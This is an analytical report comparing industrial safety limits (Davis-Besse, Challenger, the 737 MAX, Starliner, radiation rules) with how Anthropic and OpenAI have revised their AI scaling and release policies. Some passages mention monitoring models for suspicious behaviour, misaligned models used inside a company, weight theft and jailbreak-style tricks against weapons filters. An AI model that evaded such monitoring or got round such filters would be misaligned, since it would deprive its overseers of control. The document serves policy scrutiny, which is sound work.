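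FirstEnergy clearly asked for more time to save money. It is less clear that the NRC accepted a risk it would otherwise have refused, but the agency would have had little reason to consider waiting if acting sooner had cost the company nothing.

The deadline was also hard to defend because there was no technical reason for choosing exactly December 31. NRC staff had picked it to give companies five months to arrange inspections. When the commissioners' assistants asked why running the plant in early January would be worse than in late December, the staff had no good answer. Any precise limit is open to this objection, because a risk just above it is hardly different from one just below it.

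After the plant shut down, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in. The cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted. The NRC also pointed out that an inspection on December 31 would have found the same hole. The delay therefore exposed the public to the danger for seven more weeks, though it didn't cause most of the damage.

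In September 2004, the NRC (2004) made a preliminary estimate that the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of operation was six in 1,000. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) kept that figure, which is about 110 times the rate the agency had estimated in 2001. The comparison is not exact, because the later figure includes faults in pumps and in a water recirculation system that were found only after the shutdown.

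By the end of 2002, FirstEnergy had spent more than $400 million on repairs and replacement electricity (Ideastream, 2002), and the plant stayed closed until March 2004. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history (NRC, 2006). Under an agreement described in the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while trying to persuade it that the plant was safe.

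GAO reports that for more than a decade FirstEnergy had also put off changes that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost. This postponement is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the seven-week delay, and it probably did more harm.

### The Challenger launch

NASA had no binding numerical limit on the chance of losing a space shuttle, and its staff disagreed widely about what the chance was. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported estimates ranging from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

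The shuttle's flight record could not have justified the figure of one in 100,000. Challenger broke apart on the 25th shuttle flight. By the 3/n rule, the 24 successful flights before it ruled out only a failure rate above about 12%. If the true rate had been one in 100,000, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been one in 4,000. At a rate of one in 100, it would have been 22%. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or one in 68.

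Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the design did not allow for. NASA made this erosion a formal constraint on launching in July 1985, but the manager in charge of the boosters waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

In one case, erosion of the shuttle's O-rings had gone only a third of the way to causing a failure. This reassured NASA managers, who called it a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. Motherboard quotes his conclusion that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

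The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the company had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year had strained the whole programme.

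In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the common view that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She found that engineers had studied the O-ring erosion each time it appeared, judged the risk acceptable, and recorded that decision through the proper procedures. They then compared each new case with earlier ones instead of with the original design. By 1986, damaged O-rings seemed normal to both engineers and managers. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

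According to Vaughan, the managers broke no rules that night. Over many years, the schedule had shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal, so it could affect the decision without anyone consciously weighing it against the crew's safety. NASA had already postponed this launch several times, which would be odd if managers had cared only about the schedule. A manager who expected an explosion would also have had nothing to gain from launching.

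Vaughan's explanation works better for NASA than for Thiokol. Years of accepting erosion can explain why NASA's managers found the warning unconvincing. But Thiokol's managers supported their engineers at first, then reversed themselves within hours, after their customer objected. That looks much more like ordinary commercial pressure. Still, if Vaughan is even partly right, punishing people who break the rules would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because the rules had allowed the risk to grow.

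### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the limit on how often a system may fail depends on how severe the failure would be.

| Severity | Maximum probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

An engineer who rates a failure as major instead of catastrophic therefore makes its limit 10,000 times looser and exempts it from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

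Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. These ratings allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

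The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond correctly within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing also had some evidence against it. According to a 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

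After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It told airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator accepted a high rate of risk because it expected the danger to be brief. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

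The committee's report attributed much of this to commercial pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees worried that if they described MCAS as a new function, regulators might demand more certification work and training.

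This is good evidence that money influenced what Boeing told regulators and pilots. The evidence that it influenced the severity rating is weaker, because the assumption about pilots was consistent with FAA guidance and common in the industry. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also defended the certification system in 2020, concluding that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Without a competitor, Boeing's engineers might still have made the same mistake, but they would have had less reason to leave it unexamined.

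### Starliner's empty return

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. NASA required the chance of losing a crew on a standard mission to be no higher than one in 270. Before the launch, NASA estimated the chance for Starliner at about one in 295, just within the limit.

On the way to the space station, Boeing's Starliner capsule leaked helium and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed. Four of the five later recovered, and Boeing argued after weeks of tests that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers were not confident they could predict how the thrusters would behave during the descent. On August 24, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty and return the astronauts on a SpaceX vehicle the following year.

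The one-in-270 requirement seems to have played only a small part. NASA's managers attributed the decision to uncertainty about the thrusters and did not announce a revised estimate that exceeded the limit. But uncertainty alone can push the risk above a limit this low. If there was a 5% chance that engineers had misunderstood the thrusters, and a 10% chance that the crew would die in that case, this would add a risk of one in 200.

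Starliner landed safely in September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because even a one-in-20 risk usually ends well. Boeing recorded losses of $523 million on the programme that year, though only part of this came from the decision. In February 2026, NASA placed the flight in its most serious mishap category.

Caution was easier for NASA than it had been at Davis-Besse or before the Challenger launch. The agency had another way to bring the astronauts home, and Boeing, which had argued against the decision, bore much of the cost because its contract was fixed-price. NASA's leaders also said they had Challenger and the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia in mind. The case shows that an organization can put safety ahead of an important contractor's interests, but not that it would do so if it had to bear the whole cost.

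### US radiation standards

The US government is openly loosening a radiation standard. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its radiation rules, arguing that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the cost. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told his department to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, from its rules. In July, the NRC also proposed replacing ALARA.

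The dose limits that would remain are less protective than they may appear. A US nuclear worker may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year. On the common assumption that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds about 5% to the risk of fatal cancer, a year at the limit adds a risk of

0.05 × 5% = 0.25%, or 1 in 400

Workers at US reactors typically receive closer to one millisievert, which adds a risk of about one in 20,000. Much of the difference comes from employers' efforts to keep doses below the limit, so if they stopped, risks could rise a great deal without anyone exceeding it.

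Scientists dispute whether small doses of radiation cause cancer in proportion to their size, as the linear no-threshold model assumes. Critics point out that cells can repair some damage and that studies of regions with high natural radiation have not found a clear increase in cancer. The effects of very small doses are hard to detect because cancer is so common. Defenders cite a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the US, in which cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers with low total exposure. The NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model in 2021.

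The economic argument for change is better. Reducing one person's dose by ten millisieverts prevents about 0.0005 deaths under the linear model. A plant that spends $50,000 to do this is spending $100 million per life saved, and the money could save many more lives elsewhere. Strict rules may also cause deaths from air pollution if they prevent utilities from building reactors that would replace coal plants. Opponents reply that existing plants already comply.

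However, this argument supports capping what companies must spend for each unit of dose they prevent, not dropping their duty to make cheap reductions. The evidence on low doses has not become more reassuring since 2021, so the main reason for the change seems to be a new judgment about costs. The government is entitled to make that judgment, and it has published a draft that opponents can criticize before it takes effect.

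### How far the comparison with AI goes

When the risk is uncertain, the side that has to prove its case is likely to lose. At Davis-Besse and before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to stop had to show that going ahead was dangerous. NRC staff believed they needed proof of a leak to shut Davis-Besse down for violating its operating rules, but they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. With Starliner, the burden was on the people who wanted to go ahead, and they could not show that it was safe.

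These cases don't show how often expensive limits are relaxed, because investigators mostly study disasters and near misses. For example, nobody wrote a long report about the ten reactors whose owners met the NRC's deadline, although some of those owners met it at little cost because they had already planned to shut down.

These cases probably make AI look safer than it is in one respect. FirstEnergy had to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close its plant, and its employees faced prosecution for misleading the commission. In most countries, an AI developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a general-purpose model. The developer itself gathers the evidence, estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable.

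Mistakes in AI risk estimates may also take longer to come to light. The NRC had inspection results from six similar reactors and decades of reports about boric acid, and it still overlooked the corrosion. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, and an estimate that is 100 times too low may not produce evidence as obvious as a hole in a reactor lid.

In another respect, caution should be easier for AI developers. FirstEnergy could not sell electricity from its reactor while inspecting it, but a developer can keep selling its old model while testing a new one, much as NASA could use another capsule. Waiting then costs the developer only the extra revenue from the new model, at least until customers start leaving for a rival's model.

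## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training and releasing models whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if a careful company stops alone, it may let careless ones take the lead. The argument has some force, but by then a pause would also have cost Anthropic far more than when it made the promise, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. The company has since held models back and delayed a training run, although its policy required neither.

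### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". It does not give a number for what level of risk is acceptable.

Instead, the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired a level of ability with a set of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the next level's safeguards ready before a model reached that level. If it could not, it had committed to pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic described ASL-3 in some detail and promised to define ASL-4 before developing any ASL-3 model.

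The policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent. A commercial rival with a better product would not have qualified. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

### Wider exceptions in 2024 and 2025

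An earlier exception covered a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended it to any sufficiently careless competitor. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

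Before releasing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four small lapses. In one, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That is a sensible reason, but the company was also relaxing a rule it had just broken. Version 2.0 also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

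In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, without having fully defined ASL-4. Critics said it had broken its promise. In Anthropic's defence, it had already removed the promise from the policy, recorded the change in the changelog, and listed some abilities that would require more than ASL-3. It had also not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

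The critics have the stronger case, at least on the spirit of the promise. Anthropic had promised to define the next level by the time it *developed* a model at the current one, and it had probably done much of the work on Opus 4 before the end of March. In February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". The promise was useful because it would have made the company decide what ASL-4 required before it had a model that needed those protections.

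Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic argued that the weapons risks at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, even if Anthropic may be right that theft is less likely. The timing is awkward because Anthropic would have had to delay the release or change the standard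 if it could not meet the old one by May 22, and outsiders cannot tell whether it could.

Even so, the policy had an effect that month. Anthropic released Opus 4 with new filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to build them. It also says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". So Anthropic kept the limit, in a slightly reduced form, when doing so was fairly easy.

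### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, test its models' alignment, and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that malicious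 insiders, including the chief executive, could not do much with the model.

Anthropic's own plans therefore mostly describe work it will do, while the recommendations specify how safe the result must be. The company could complete all of that work and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

Some of the plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Such goals can still get results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed an automated system for finding holes in its weapons filters on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic already expected that research project to succeed, and a goal that required it to give up a release would be a harder test.

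### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but they now depend on its competitors. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, limits them to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The table compares these promises with the old rules for a model whose required safeguards are not ready.

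| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are | Pause | No firm promise; Anthropic uses its best judgment |

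The last row is probably the most important. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it could show that a rival was behaving dangerously. Under version 3.4, it may continue unless it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. NASA and the NRC made similar mistakes by putting the burden of proof on the people who wanted to stop.

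The words "every competitor" also make the condition hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals and is 80% confident that each has adequate safeguards. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is too low to count as strong evidence. Even at 95% confidence in each, the chance is only about 81%.

The promise to delay when ahead also lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic leads by three months and its competitors keep moving, the promise will lapse after about three months of delay. A developer that needed a year to make a model safe could therefore pause for three months and then resume development with the safety work unfinished.

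Outside these cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Their decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in the argument. The policy does not require this approval when the argument is that the benefits are very large, even though an enthusiastic company can make that argument about almost any model.

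### Amendments since February

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since the rewrite. In April, version 3.1 made clear that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These were modest improvements, though version 3.1 did not commit the company to pausing.

Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon. The old threshold covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires a more capable model but less damage, it is hard to say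 whether the rule became stricter overall.

In July, version 3.4 made the threshold for automated research harder to cross in one respect. If AI tools tripled the pace of research but chip shortages and harder problems cancelled the gain, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect accelerating progress. The company also stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see them, and the rest of that staff gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic must now tell the public when it has removed something.

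### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The first comes from the introduction to version 3.0 itself, and the others from Anthropic's announcement of it:

- The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful one pauses, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.
- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time they finished.
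- Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organization RAND describes its top security standard, intended to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

None of these reasons is evidence that AI is less dangerous than Anthropic thought in 2023. The ambiguity of the tests is, if anything, a reason for more caution, and Anthropic treated it as one with Opus 4. The points about competitors and governments concern what Anthropic would lose by keeping its promise and how much good keeping it would do. They could still justify a change, since a pause that makes the world more dangerous is bad policy. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, "has not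 yet arisen".

The point about impossible safeguards is the strongest. If a company cannot reach the required level of security without a government's help, a promise to wait for it could mean giving up frontier development for good. Anthropic said it could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Dropping the promise openly was better than weakening it that way, but Anthropic could have kept it for the safeguards within its power and dropped it only for the rest.

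Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped to shape the new policy, also argued in an essay on LessWrong that employees had an incentive to understate danger under the old policy. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to stop, so they had a reason to conclude that it had not, or to interpret the required safeguards generously. He argued that the company can be more honest about what it finds if a finding of danger no longer triggers an automatic pause.

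### A threshold crossed in November

Events in November 2026 offer some support for Karnofsky's argument. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and that its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not count as having crossed the threshold.

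The threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company facing an automatic pause could easily have used this estimate to support the opposite conclusion, that it had not met the threshold.

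However, Anthropic had other reasons to be frank. METR had just published its view, and a company that hides important facts from investors in a prospectus can be sued. The finding also had relatively minor consequences for Anthropic, because the new policy did not require it to stop. Version 2.2 had required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 at a very similar threshold. Anthropic would have had to show that it had them, pause, or invoke its competitor clause.

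The rewrite therefore mattered within nine months. Karnofsky may be right that the old policy would have discouraged Anthropic from admitting it had crossed the threshold. But the admission was valuable under the old policy mainly because Anthropic then had to act on it. A policy that makes the admission easier is an improvement only if Anthropic still acts.

One way to keep both advantages would be to have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had no shares in Anthropic and reached its judgment first. If the outside body's finding automatically triggered a pause, Anthropic's staff would have less opportunity to bias the result. The company would still have a reason to withhold evidence, so the outside body would need thorough access.

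### Had others relied on the promise?

Many critics objected more to Anthropic withdrawing the old policy than to the new one. They argued that people had taken jobs at Anthropic, defended it in public or supported its approach to regulation partly because it had promised to stop if necessary. Anthropic replied that it had always described the policy as a living document. That is true, but the description warned people that details might change and did not prepare them for Anthropic to drop its central promise.

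Anthropic had also wanted people to rely on the commitment. Its strategy was a "race to the top", in which its example would push other companies to improve. Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. A company that gains staff and influence from a promise owes something to the people who believed it, even if the company later has good reasons to change course.

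If the developer best known for its pause commitment concludes that no company can sustain one, its rivals may have an easy excuse to weaken theirs. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* when Anthropic announced the change that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

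Williams and Freund at GovAI gave version 3.0 a mixed verdict, with good reason. The old promise may never have been believable for the most demanding safety levels, and the new Risk Reports have given outsiders much more to examine. This process led to both METR's criticism of the February report and the disclosure that Anthropic's weapons filters had been off for some contractors. But the policy, which used to require Anthropic to stop in certain circumstances, now mostly requires it to explain why it continued, and readers who find a serious problem in a Risk Report can do little except complain.

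### How much did commercial pressure matter?

Anthropic's executives acknowledged that competitors influenced the decision. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that stopping would not help anyone. This is the marginal-risk argument, but a company that simply didn't want to lose customers would say the same thing.

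By the time of the rewrite, a pause would have meant giving up far more money than when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023. On February 12, twelve days before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It said its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, to an annual rate of $14 billion, or about $1.2 billion a month. Anthropic would not have lost all of this during a pause, because it could have kept selling its old models, but investors at that valuation were paying for future models.

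Nobody has published evidence that investors asked for the change, and the funding arrived before Anthropic announced it, but the timing is still suggestive. Anthropic had written in a notice dated February 10 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Crossing that threshold mainly required a written case about the risk of misalignment, and Anthropic published such a report anyway. The next thresholds had more demanding requirements.

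A dispute with the Pentagon complicates the explanation. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and pressed him to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Within days, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

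The meeting is unlikely to have caused the rewrite. Anthropic had dated at least one goal in its new Roadmap February 19, and the long Risk Report it published with the policy must have taken weeks to write. In the dispute that same week, Anthropic accepted a serious commercial loss to keep a different limit, so it was not willing to drop every restriction that cost it money. But a pause threatened its technological lead, and losing that is harder to survive than losing a customer.

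Commercial pressure was probably a necessary part of the explanation, because Anthropic's main argument for the change depended on its having competitors. Anthropic may still have made that argument sincerely, and the best evidence on that is what the company did once it was free to continue.

### Model 2 and other models held back

Anthropic finished training a model known publicly as Model 2 in July 2026. It assessed the model in its August Risk Report and said it did not plan to release it. Model 2 was still unreleased in early November, as were two later models that had finished training by October.

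Anthropic held models back this year at least partly for safety reasons. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused launches among the voluntary safety measures that Amodei described. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic is delaying the general release of some newer models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. The post also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

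Giving up four months is a real sacrifice in this industry, and Anthropic did so right after dropping its pause commitment. Model 2 is a weaker example, because a company that expects to finish a better model within weeks may have commercial reasons to skip a release, such as the cost of running the model or of preparing a launch it would soon have to repeat.

Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't reduce the risks of using the model inside the company. One of those risks is the automation of AI research, for which Anthropic has now crossed its own threshold. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People often overestimate such gains, but even a threefold gain would mean that unreleased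 models are helping Anthropic build more powerful ones.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it first needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress fell short.

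Anthropic stopped a training run because its safeguards were not good enough, which resembles what the 2023 policy would have required. But Anthropic set the standard privately and will decide for itself when it has met it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the new one. The post still accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed it on October 26 in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

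Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

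Two or three days of lost progress is about 6% of the six-week delay. The loss is probably this small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving training methods and running smaller experiments, and the postponed model will benefit from what they learn. The delay is also meant to make the model safer, so the six weeks may still be valuable if they produce much better security. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, the company is giving up much less than half its lead.

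The stock market is little help in judging the cost. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed.

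Other measures in the essay may matter more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Because this wait applies to every such model, it can achieve more than a longer wait that happens only once. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued the practice throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

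Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had at least begun to answer this by writing down in advance some of the test results that would make it stop.

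## Have OpenAI and other developers kept to their release limits?

OpenAI appears to have kept to its written release limit with Astra in September 2026, but it had loosened that limit in 2025, and it decided for itself whether Astra met it. The records of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to judge because their rules were vaguer or unfinished. Their clearest lapses are late safety reports and, at xAI, a missed deadline.

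A company can weaken its rules, break them, or follow rules that were too weak to begin with. Critics often treat these as the same failure, but each has a different remedy. Enforcement would help against a company that breaks its rules, but not against one that rewrites them before a release.

### OpenAI's rules before and after April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. On February 7, 2025, it still described the framework's release rule as current (OpenAI, 2025), but it replaced the rule on April 15.

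| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or below | At the Critical level, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Evidence about safeguards | Run the same tests again on the protected model | Assess each safeguard separately |
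| Categories | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

The old rule set a clearer limit on release. If a model with safeguards in place could still write valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, its grade was "high" and OpenAI could not release it. Under the new rule, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI dropped the grades "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work, even though "medium" had been the highest grade at which it could release a model.

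OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a stronger set of requirements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the dangers of using a misaligned model inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions are fair. Rerunning the same tests was a poor way to check safeguards, because a model can refuse every test question and still fall for a trick that nobody tried. OpenAI's new process is better, but it no longer sets a fixed level that test results must reach.

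OpenAI made one threshold stricter in 2025. Under the 2023 version, a model counted as critical for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. The new version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Without that change, OpenAI would have had less reason to put Astra at the Critical level.

The company also gave up its yearly safety drills, which were partly meant to show how it would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". It said continuous attempts to break its own safeguards were a better use of effort. Those attempts may be better for finding technical flaws, but they don't test whether executives would hold back a valuable product.

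### The missing category

Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would rate a model high for persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent", someone who can shift opinion across a nation. OpenAI warned that such a model could dramatically affect elections, and the framework barred the release of models rated high. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, one level below. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

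OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society had to address much of the problem. It said it would instead investigate misuse and rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepted that society must respond but called the argument "entirely unpersuasive", because society's role did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

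OpenAI weakened its rules in this case but did not break them. It released o3 the day after the revision that dropped the persuasion category, so the model received no persuasion grade and outsiders never learned how close it came to the high level. There is no evidence that o3 would have reached that level, so the timing does not show that OpenAI dropped the category so that it could release the model.

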